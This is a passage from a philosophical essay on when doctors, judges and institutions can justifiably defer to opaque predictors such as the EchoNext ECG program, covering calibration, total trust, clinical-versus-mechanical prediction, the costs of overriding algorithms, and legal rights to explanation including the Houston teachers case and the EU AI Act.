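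Arithmetic provides a simple illustration. One calculator finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them one at a time. Another uses the formula

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Two methods can always give the same answer and still work differently. If one of them multiplies and then halves, a perfect description of that process would be false of the other. Similarly, an accurate account of how EchoNext works might suggest a hypothesis about how disease alters the heart's activity, but doctors would need other evidence, such as experiments on hearts, to confirm it.

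Oh and Jin accept that a person can be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without any of this, so their argument does not count against the doctor who wants only a diagnosis. An explanation can also help her even if it reveals nothing new about hearts. If it showed that the network was responding to age, she would have a reason to distrust it with young athletes. Showing that a model is badly connected to the world takes less evidence than showing that it is well connected.

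Explanations can be used this way only if they are faithful, which is hard to check. Schuster and Boge point out that researchers usually have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they have nothing to compare an explanation with. The most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, but nobody could grasp it, and every simplification leaves something out. They propose that each method should give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases, and that different methods should then agree. They concede that methods can agree and all be wrong, which is why they want researchers to test each one separately first.

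In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people could avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models they can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses only a person's age, sex and number of earlier offences. It predicted arrests within two years about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used.

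Rudin's example is persuasive for data like that, where each entry already means something to a person. A single voltage in an ECG means very little to a doctor, so she could read a whole rule about thousands of them and still learn nothing from it. Rudin and her colleagues have also built networks that justify a classification by showing similar parts of stored pictures. A user can compare the new picture with a stored one, but the network learned its standard of similarity from examples, so she may not be able to see why it treats them as alike.

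Oh and Jin's argument also limits what a readable model can offer. Someone who reads Rudin's rules knows exactly what the model does, but not whether the rules reflect how people behave or how the police choose whom to arrest. The model still needs testing, just as the nurse's checklist does.

The user of a readable rule can sometimes foresee a failure that no trial has measured. A doctor who knows that a rule depends on heart rate can ignore it for a patient whose pacemaker sets the rate. With an opaque program, she would have to wait for tests on enough patients with pacemakers to learn whether it failed for them. If the opaque program found more disease overall, she would have to weigh the extra cases against the failures she could have foreseen with the readable rule.

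## When to defer to a predictor that forecasts better than you

Advocates of deference think the doctor should settle such trade-offs by using whichever forecasts, the program's or her own, would make her beliefs more accurate and her decisions better on average. An explanation of the program matters, they think, only if it changes how the two compare, for instance by showing that the program will fail for a certain patient.

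### The deference formula

Let $\pi$ stand for your probabilities before you consult the predictor, and $P(A)$ for the predictor's probability that $A$ is true, whatever that turns out to be. Haim Gaifman (1988) gave the standard formula for deference:

$$\pi(A \mid P(A) = q) = q.$$

You defer to a predictor about $A$ if your probability for $A$, supposing that the predictor's probability for $A$ is $q$, is also $q$. For example, a doctor defers to a program about heart disease if she would adopt whatever probability it gave.

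The formula also constrains her probability before she sees the output. If she gives probability 0.2 to an output of 40% and probability 0.8 to an output of 2.5%, her own probability must be the weighted average, $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.025 = 0.1$.

The formula doesn't refer to how the predictor works, so it applies equally to a readable rule and an opaque network. It doesn't specify which predictors she should defer to, though. To decide that, she needs to know how their outputs have compared with the facts.

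### Calibration and discrimination

*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of how decision-makers can use expert opinion, defines an expert as *calibrated* if her stated probabilities equal the long-run frequencies. For example, it rains on 70% of the days on which she gives rain a 70% chance.

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell cases apart by giving higher probabilities to patients who are ill than to those who are not. A predictor can have either property without the other. For example, three programs might assess the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have heart disease.

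| Program | Output | Patients who receive it | Patients among them who are ill | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 |
| B | 40% | 200 | 80 | 0.0675 overall |
| | 2.5% | 800 | 20 | |
| C | 80% | 200 | 80 | 0.10 overall |
| | 5% | 800 | 20 | |

The last column is the Brier score, a common measure of error. If $p_i$ is the output for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, then the score is

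$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Program A gives every patient the base rate, the overall frequency of the disease. It is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. Program B is also calibrated, and it identifies a group that makes up a fifth of the patients but includes most of the ill ones. Program C separates the patients exactly as well as B, but its estimates are twice as high as they should be, so it scores worse than A.

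A doctor who knows Program C's record can easily correct it by halving every output to get B's forecasts. When C outputs 80%, she should believe 40%, so she learns from C without deferring to it. Human forecasters can be harder to correct. *Learning from Experts* describes work by Bayarri and DeGroot on experts who want influence over a decision-maker and can sometimes gain it by misreporting their probabilities.

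Even when a patient resembles those in the program's record, the doctor may know something about him that the program does not use.

### More information or better judgement

Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert has more information than you. For example, if a friend watched last night's match and you didn't, you can adopt her opinion about the score. An analyst expert is better than you at judging what a given body of information supports. An accountant may be better at this even if you have read every document she has, and more.

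If you know something relevant, $E$, that the accountant does not, you should not just adopt her present opinion. You should defer to the probability she gives to $A$ on the supposition that $E$ is true:

$$\pi(A \mid P(A \mid E) = q) = q.$$

With a human adviser, you can usually get this number by telling her about $E$ and asking again.

EchoNext is an analyst with respect to the ECG, because it has the same trace as the cardiologist and judges it better. But she may also know that an ultrasound last week showed a healthy heart. She then needs the probability of disease given both the trace and the ultrasound, which EchoNext can't provide because it has no input for the ultrasound. She has to work out for herself how much the ultrasound should change the forecast.

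### Total trust

Gaifman's formula also has difficulty with advisers who doubt their own authority. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such advisers modest. Suppose you want to defer on every subject to the best-informed person in the room, and she is only 70% sure that she is that person. On the supposition that she is, you are 100% sure of it, so you cannot match her opinion on that question, although you may have every reason to defer to her.

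A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits too much. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 20%. If she learned that her opinions were the expert's, she could work out the truth, so the repaired principle allows you to defer to her even though any bet she chose for you using her actual opinions would lose.

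They propose a principle called total trust. Let $X$ be any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a bet, let $E_\pi(X)$ be your estimate of it, and let $E_P(X)$ be the predictor's. You totally trust the predictor if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E_P(X) \geq t\big) \geq t.$$

So if you learn only that the predictor's estimate is at least 10, yours should also be at least 10. The principle implies the same for "at most". For a yes-or-no claim, $X$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false, and the estimates are probabilities.

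The main theorem connects this principle with decisions. Take any set of options, and let $S$ be the strategy of choosing whichever option is best according to the predictor's probabilities. You totally trust the predictor if and only if, for every set of options and every option $O$ in it,

$$E_\pi(S) \geq E_\pi(O).$$

You would let the predictor make any decision for you, using its probabilities and the values you assign to the outcomes.

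One half of the proof shows that without total trust you would sometimes refuse to delegate. Suppose that, on learning that the predictor's estimate of $X$ is at least 10, you would estimate $X$ at only 8. Suppose also that you can receive either $X$ or a fixed sum just under 10. If you delegated the choice, you would receive $X$ whenever the predictor's estimate was at least 10, which is when you expect $X$ to be worth only 8. You would expect to do better by taking the fixed sum every time.

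The other half shows that total trust must fail if you would refuse to delegate some decision. Suppose you expect some option to do better than the strategy $S$. If you totally trusted the predictor, at least one of its possible opinions would also have to give some option a higher expected value than $S$. Consider the possible opinion that gives its own top-ranked option the largest expected advantage over $S$. Whenever the predictor holds that opinion, $S$ selects that option, so the true advantage is zero, and you would estimate it as zero. A modest predictor still estimates a positive advantage because it is unsure which opinion it holds. This difference between your estimate and the predictor's violates total trust.

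The theorem assumes a finite number of possibilities, exact probabilities and a chooser who maximises expected value. It also covers only deference on every subject at once, whereas people would defer to EchoNext only about hearts. For deference on a single subject, Dorst and colleagues have proved that willingness to delegate implies total trust, but they have only conjectured the converse.

*Local Trust*, an essay on the same theory, shows how you can defer to a forecaster on one subject without always adopting her probability. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%, and you would give it 40% without her help. If you learn that her forecast is at least 75%, you raise your probability to 75%, but if you learn that it is exactly 75%, you raise yours only to 70%.

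| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 |
| 25% | 52 | 13 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

Suppose somebody offers you a ticket each day for £72 that pays £100 if it rains. If you relied on your own 40% probability of rain, you would never buy one and would make nothing. If you relied on Alice's forecasts, you would buy on 36 days, win £28 on 27 of them and lose £72 on nine, for a profit of £108. But if you used each forecast to revise your own probability and relied on that, you would buy only on the six days when she was certain, and make £168.

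So you can be right to prefer Alice's probabilities to your own and still improve on them once you hear them. Under Gaifman's formula you could not improve on them, because your revised probability would equal hers.

Dorst and colleagues also show that you totally trust a predictor's estimate of one quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure counts as reasonable if each person expects her own estimate to do better on it than any other number she could name. Doing better on one such measure, the Brier score, is not enough. They describe an adviser whom you expect to have a better Brier score than you on every claim, but whom you still should not totally trust. So a hospital that compares only Brier scores has not shown that a program is the better guide for every decision. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023)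 addresses the remaining problem of connecting trust on all subjects with measures of a predictor's overall accuracy.

### People against formulas

Whether people should defer to a predictor in practice depends on how their forecasts compare with its forecasts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas usually did at least as well as the clinicians.

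Later reviews confirmed this on a larger scale. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly better than the human judges in 64, about equal in 64, and worse in eight. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) estimated that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%, depending on the analysis. Experience did not remove the clinicians' disadvantage, and they did worse relative to the mechanical methods when they had interviewed the person.

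The formulas' average advantage is modest, and in about half the studies people and formulas predicted about equally well. Many of the formulas were simple equations that anyone could read, so the studies support deferring to accurate predictors in general but do not show that opaque ones deserve as much deference. The studies also mostly compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, whereas a doctor using EchoNext has seen its output and must decide whether to overrule it.

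### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate.

The size of the change depends on how strongly the new fact points the other way. Suppose that a newly broken leg is 450 times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out to a film. The odds that he will go then fall from nine to one to one to 50, or about 2%:

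$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{450} = \frac{1}{50}.$$

Now suppose you learn only that he looks tired, and tiredness is one and a half times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out. The odds that he goes out fall from 9:1 to 6:1, which is still a probability of about 86%. To reverse a 90% forecast, a clue has to be more than nine times as common among people for whom the forecast is wrong as among those for whom it is right. A broken leg is such a clue, but most impressions of a person are too weak.

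Both calculations assume that the equation does not already account for the clue. If the equation includes the professor's working hours, and he looks tired because he has worked late all week, then lowering the forecast because he looks tired counts the same fact twice.

If a cardiologist overrules EchoNext because the ECG trace looks normal to her, she is relying on information the program also had, and her reading of it is on average less accurate. She has a better reason to overrule the program if she has information it lacked, such as an ultrasound from last week.

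Many cases are less clear. If the patient is an athlete, training may have changed his heart in ways that show on the trace, and the doctor cannot tell whether the network's prediction already accounts for this. A readable formula would let her check. An advocate of deference can therefore agree that explanations are valuable, because they would help the doctor avoid counting a fact twice or leaving it out.

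### What overriding costs

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the doctor is right in 40 of them. The program is then right in the other 60. If she overrules it every time, she gains 40 correct answers and loses 60, so she ends up with 20 fewer than if she had deferred. In general, if she is right in a share $r$ of $n$ disagreements, overruling the program in all of them changes the number of correct answers by

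$$n(2r - 1).$$

When both kinds of error are equally bad, a person's overrides of the predictor are justified only if she is right in more than half of them.

EchoNext's published accuracy was 77% and the cardiologists' was 64%, which implies a low value of $r$. If they disagreed on 260 of every 1,000 patients, for example, the cardiologists would be right in 65 of those cases and EchoNext in 195.

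But a doctor can overrule the program in only some of the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in ten of the 100 cases she knows something important that the program did not receive, and she is right in eight of those ten. If she overrules it only in those ten, she gains eight correct answers and loses two, so she improves on the program even though it forecasts better than she does. Whether she should be allowed to overrule it therefore depends on whether she can pick the right cases.

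The evidence suggests that most people are bad at choosing when to overrule a predictor. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people evidently have useful information and know when to use it.

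In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the system and hurt when the system was better. The 2025 comparison fits this pattern, since cardiologists who saw EchoNext's results still did worse than the program.

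People also fail to overrule systems when they should. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For some doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%, though all of them were free to ignore the chatbot. A doctor who resolved never to overrule a program would repeat every error it made.

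### Whether an authority's judgement replaces your reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a strong form of deference, called preemptionism, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. On this view, a cardiologist who accepts EchoNext as an authority would set aside her own reading of the trace.

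The main argument for preemptionism resembles the calculation about overriding a predictor. If the authority is right more often than you are, and you also weigh your own reasons, you will sometimes depart from her opinion. Most of those departures will be mistakes, so you would do better to adopt her opinion every time.

The argument is good when your departures are no better than your ordinary judgement, but it fails for the doctor who overrules the program only when she has a broken-leg case. If $R$ stands for your own reasons, replacing them is harmless only if

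$$\pi(A \mid P(A) = q \text{ and } R) = q,$$

which means that, once you know the predictor's probability, your reasons make no further difference. This is plausible for the cardiologist's glance at the trace but false for last week's ultrasound.

Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set their own reasons aside cannot tell when an authority has gone badly wrong. She is especially worried about predatory experts, who exploit people's trust to abuse them. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else.

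A preemptionist can reply that an authority's answer replaces only our reasons about the question itself, and that we keep our reasons to doubt the authority. A doctor who sees that an electrode has fallen off may ignore the program's output. But often the only sign that an authority has failed is an absurd answer, and we need some of our own beliefs about the subject to recognise that an answer is absurd. If a program reports a high risk of heart disease for a training dummy, a doctor knows something is wrong because she knows dummies have no hearts.

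*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this dispute to machines. It treats authority as a relation between two parties, whereas expertise requires meeting an absolute standard. EchoNext could therefore be an authority for a family doctor without being accurate enough to count as an expert. The paper also discusses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a layperson only if it is in a better position to know, she recognises this, and it helps her achieve her aims as a believer. Under this definition, the strange app on Bertrand's phone could be infallible without being an authority for him, because he doesn't know that it is infallible.

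*Epistemic Deference to AI* rejects preemptionism, the view that a more reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. It argues that the usual objections to this view are stronger when the system is opaque and gives few signs that it has failed. It concludes that users should treat an output as one reason among others, and adds that this keeps them engaged and makes them less likely to lose the skills they need to check the system.

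Someone who weighs evidence well must do better by considering both the program's output and the ultrasound, since both are part of her evidence. But most people seem to give their own impressions too much weight, and they may do better by simply deferring to the program. A hospital could allow for both kinds of doctor by letting them overrule the program only because of facts it did not receive, and by recording how each override turned out. A doctor whose overrides were right less than half the time would have good reason to stop, even if each one had seemed well founded when she made it.

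## Why acting on others may require reasons they can examine

A hospital that records how often its doctors are right to override a predictor is trying to get as many correct answers as possible. Its patients want that too, but a patient may also want to question the answer in her own case, and a high average accuracy doesn't help her do that. Philosophers who make this argument usually accept that an unexplained predictor can justify a belief, but deny that the belief is enough to justify an action whose consequences fall on someone else.

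*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) compares a network that identifies birds with an expert bird-watcher who recognises a flycatcher but cannot describe how. On a reliabilist view, both can justify the belief that the bird is a flycatcher. A prisoner's risk score is different because a judge may keep him in jail partly because of it. Smart and colleagues hold that using such a score also requires moral justification. The prisoner must be able to challenge the decision, new facts must be able to overturn it, and a person must be accountable for it. Because nobody can argue with a network, they want institutions to surround it with a "wrapper" of human procedures that meet these requirements.

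Smart and colleagues blame the prisoner's difficulty partly on opacity, but a printed table that awards points for age and past convictions also has no place for anything else he might say. New facts can count only if there is a hearing at which the judge may depart from the score. On Goldman's version of reliabilism, a judge who ignores good evidence against the score loses his justification for believing it, so Smart and colleagues are wrong to claim that reliabilism leaves no room for defeat. But the judge may never get that evidence if nobody has to hear the prisoner. The case for the wrapper therefore holds whether or not anyone can explain the score.

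### From a doctor's belief to her act

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a similar distinction in medicine. They use computational reliabilism to argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable program's output. They then argue that this belief is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on it.

In one example, a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the program, so believing it doesn't determine which group is right. The belief need only be about the odds, as it was for the patients rECHOmmend flagged.

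Doctors would disagree about the baby in the same way if the warning came from a blood test they fully understood. The example therefore shows that accurate information leaves a choice to make, not that anyone is owed an explanation of how the program works. Similarly, Durán and Jongsma say that if a program ranks treatments by how long they prolong life, a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering needs to see and discuss the alternatives. They want her doctor to be able to explain what each treatment would mean for her, which does not require explaining the algorithm.

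Whether people are owed the reasons behind an output depends on further arguments about what they need to protect themselves, about public power, and about professional responsibility.

### Planning and contesting

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot adapt his behaviour to rules he does not know, and he cannot show that anyone has made a mistake. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting errors corrected. She argues that people's interest in informed self-advocacy is strong enough to justify a right to explanation, provided that explanations protect that interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden. People hold this right against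 institutions that have authority over them and that they cannot realistically avoid.

One of her examples is the Australian government's automated search for overpaid welfare benefits. The program spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned A\$26,000 in one half of the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. The program would treat her as having earned A\$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no income, and she would get a bill. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their individual cases.

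Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people a general description of their rules, the reasons for those rules, and free help from experts, such as caseworkers, in using this information. She thinks a description of each decision tailored to the person would cost too much.

The Australian rule was one line of arithmetic, though, and a trained network may not follow any rule that people can state. Vredenburgh suggests describing such a network with a simpler model that gives roughly the same outputs. Rudin's objection applies, since a person would get a false account of why she was refused wherever the simpler model differs from the network. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be impossible to describe accurately enough. Where the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or decides on entitlements, the right she defends rules out procedures that leave people unable to understand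 how to comply. She allows rougher explanations where a system distributes benefits.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report two common complaints about such a right. The first is that it would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human institutions, and the second is that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use the explanations. Free expert help would partly answer the second complaint. The first has less force against Vredenburgh, because she applies the right to human bureaucracies too.

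Her argument fits the defendant much better than the patient. The defendant cannot refuse his risk score, and he has a strong interest in knowing what would have lowered it. Patients can't plan what their ECGs will show, and those who distrust EchoNext can decline the scan.

### Power that citizens can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what officials and companies owe to the community as a whole. He focuses on governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. On this definition, a social media company governs when it uses software to decide which posts to remove.

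1. Governing power is normally permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it.
2. For both conditions to hold, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether they do.
3. Members can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So those who govern owe the community explanations.

The second step is the controversial one, because a government might follow proper procedures in secret. In an earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up someone else's rubbish. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority, because she cannot show that anybody appointed her.

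The example is persuasive about who holds power but less so about how they reach decisions. English and American juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts. Many people still accept their power because they know how courts select jurors, what evidence jurors may hear and how a convicted person can appeal. Lazar can agree, because he allows officials to meet the requirement by explaining a system of decisions rather than each decision. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) emphasises, he wants the community to be able to judge the system, which is different from helping each person understand her own result.

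A court that uses an opaque program could go some way towards this by publishing the program's purpose, training data and test results, and the name of the official who approved it. But Lazar also wants evidence that the powerful decide for the right reasons. If a decision should depend on whether something was a person's fault, a mere correlation with bad outcomes is not the right kind of reason, however accurate the program is. Officials who cannot tell what their program responds to will find it hard to rule out that it relies on such a correlation.

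### Taking responsibility

Critics of opaque programs say that doctors cannot be responsible for a diagnosis they cannot explain, so nobody is responsible when the program is wrong. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already use MRI scanners without being able to fully explain how they work, and are still responsible for mistakes they make with them.

A laboratory blood test is a closer comparison to EchoNext than a scanner is, because a radiologist reaches her own diagnosis from the scan, whereas EchoNext supplies the conclusion. The doctor takes the blood test's number on trust, but she is responsible for ordering the right test, noticing if the sample came from another patient, and choosing the treatment. She can likewise give reasons for relying on EchoNext, such as that a sound trial supports it, that her patient resembles the people in the trial, and that an ultrasound is safe. A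 colleague can blame her if those reasons are bad.

She cannot say why the network flagged this trace. If it made a mistake she could not have detected, the responsibility may lie with the makers, the hospital that bought it or the certifiers who approved it. A hospital should settle who is responsible before it starts using the program. The argument is a good objection to a professional who says only that the computer decided, but it gives little support to the demand that she explain why the network flagged the trace.

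### Contesting a decision and testing a model

A model's good record does not settle a complaint about one of its decisions. If a program correctly assesses 95% of 10,000 people, it is wrong about 500, and each of them may have a legitimate complaint even though the model passed every test. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish contesting a decision from testing the model, and both from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time.

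| | Testing the model | Contesting a decision | Seeking recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Everyone the model may assess | One past decision | One person's future decision |
| Who has to make the case | Developers and institutions | The person affected | Nobody; she accepts the decision and asks for advice |
| Useful information | The model's accuracy and fairness across the population | Signs of an error or a forbidden ground in her case | A change that she can make |

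In one example, a hospital program predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he weren't a vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so the pattern makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. He can argue that he is probably among the 5% the program gets wrong.

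Yaojun's argument is weaker than it looks, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He has shown that the apparent reason for the program's prediction does not apply to him, but not that the prediction is false. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if people can get the first kind, which Yaojun has.

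He learned about the role of his diet from a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the output. Such statements are easy to produce without examining the inside of the network, but they can leave out what the person needs to know. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her only that a larger deposit would have changed the result, she will not learn of the error. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

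Discrimination is harder to detect. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race, so checking race and sex separately would reveal nothing. With $k$ forbidden characteristics, each of which can take two values, the number of combinations to check is

$$2^k - 1,$$

which is three for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer could also choose to disclose only the harmless ones.

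Huang and Grote propose letting people question the model themselves, with a limit on the number of questions to protect privacy, and giving them a caseworker who knows what to ask. Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm shows why the help matters. Several employers rejected Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him he had scored poorly. Most applicants would not have known what to do with that information, but Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw that it might be evidence of discrimination and filed a complaint.

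### Medicines that nobody could explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long worked without the explanations that critics demand of algorithms. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin and lithium because the drugs worked, even though nobody knew for about 70 years how aspirin relieves pain, and doctors are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder.

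London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so drugs that suppress them seemed certain to help. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo around 1990, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. A patient should therefore prefer a well-tested program to one that merely comes with a convincing explanation, and requiring explanations could lead to deaths if it made programs less accurate.

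This is a strong reply to the view that a doctor may never act without knowing the mechanism. It also fits EchoNext in important ways, because the patient who takes the risk is the one who stands to benefit, she can refuse, and her doctor can watch what happens and change course.

The published comparison of EchoNext with cardiologists does not yet support using the program in the way that drug trials support using aspirin. Drug trials measure whether patients do better, while this comparison measured how often the program and the cardiologists were right. An equivalent trial would assign some patients to doctors who use the program and others to doctors who do not, then count heart failures and deaths in each group.

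The comparison is even weaker outside medicine. A patient can stop taking lithium, but a prisoner cannot opt out of a risk score. If a perfect trial showed that courts using the score reduced crime without jailing more people, that would be a good argument for the policy, but it would not answer a prisoner who says the court has confused his record with his brother's. In medicine, by contrast, a patient who says she is allergic to aspirin does not have to take it, whatever the trials found. London's examples show that people can do without an explanation of the mechanism, but they don't show that people can do without a chance to challenge decisions about them.

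### The Houston teachers

From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, the Houston, Texas, school district based a significant part of its teachers' evaluations on value-added scores, which estimate a teacher's effect by comparing her pupils' test results with the results predicted from their earlier tests. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers could lose their jobs over these evaluations and that neither they nor the district could see how the software company SAS had calculated the scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

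The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from depriving people of property without due process of law. A job counts as property under this rule if the law or a contract limits when the employer can end it.

In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). He reasoned that the Constitution requires only that a policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and that a blunt measure can pass that test. A federal court in Tennessee had upheld similar scores on the same basis a year earlier (Midpage, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, 2017).

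Smith refused, however, to dismiss the claim that the procedure was unfair. Earlier rulings entitled a teacher facing dismissal to know the reasons in enough detail to show that they were mistaken. A typing error or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, but the district did not check the scores and the teachers could not recalculate them. Even a known error was hard to correct, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change the scores of others. Smith compared the teachers to air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. An appeal court had found it unfair that the controllers could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had thrown them away.

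He did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a company's secret prevents a public body's policy from satisfying due process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep the secret.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial, so no court decided whether the scores were accurate. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

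The controllers needed their samples but did not need to understand the chemistry of the test. Similarly, the teachers needed the data and the method so that their own expert could repeat the calculation. SAS could have supplied both, so the case is about secrecy. Smith did not have to consider a neural network, which a teacher could not fully check even if the district gave her a copy of it and her pupils' records. She could find a wrong entry and run the program again, but she still could not tell whether the network gave the correct entries sensible weights.

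### What European law grants

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disputed whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she could demand an intelligible account of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

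Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a program's output. It applies to programs used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and firing, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the program. The explanation must cover the program's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can create exceptions, and the article does not itself entitle her to a new decision.

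The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

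A European teacher in the Houston teachers' position would then have a right to an explanation. A patient flagged by a program like EchoNext generally would not, because the Act regulates medical devices separately from the listed uses.

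## What a track record shows, and for which cases

Nearly everyone who uses an unexplained predictor relies on its track record. A doctor cites EchoNext's trial, and a court defends its risk score by citing how often the score has been right. Reliabilists and critics of unexplained accuracy can accept the same record and still disagree about what it shows. Reliabilists treat it as evidence that the predictor tends to be right over some range of cases, so they have to say which range matters for the next patient. The critics doubt that past successes are much evidence about that patient.

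### One output, many records

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of her window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. On Goldman's reliabilist theory, whether her belief is justified depends on the reliability of the type of process that produced it. But the process in her eyes and brain belongs to endlessly many types, each with its own success rate. Smith is using her eyes, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass she can see through. People are good at the second task but usually bad at the third. Reliabilism can't settle whether her belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

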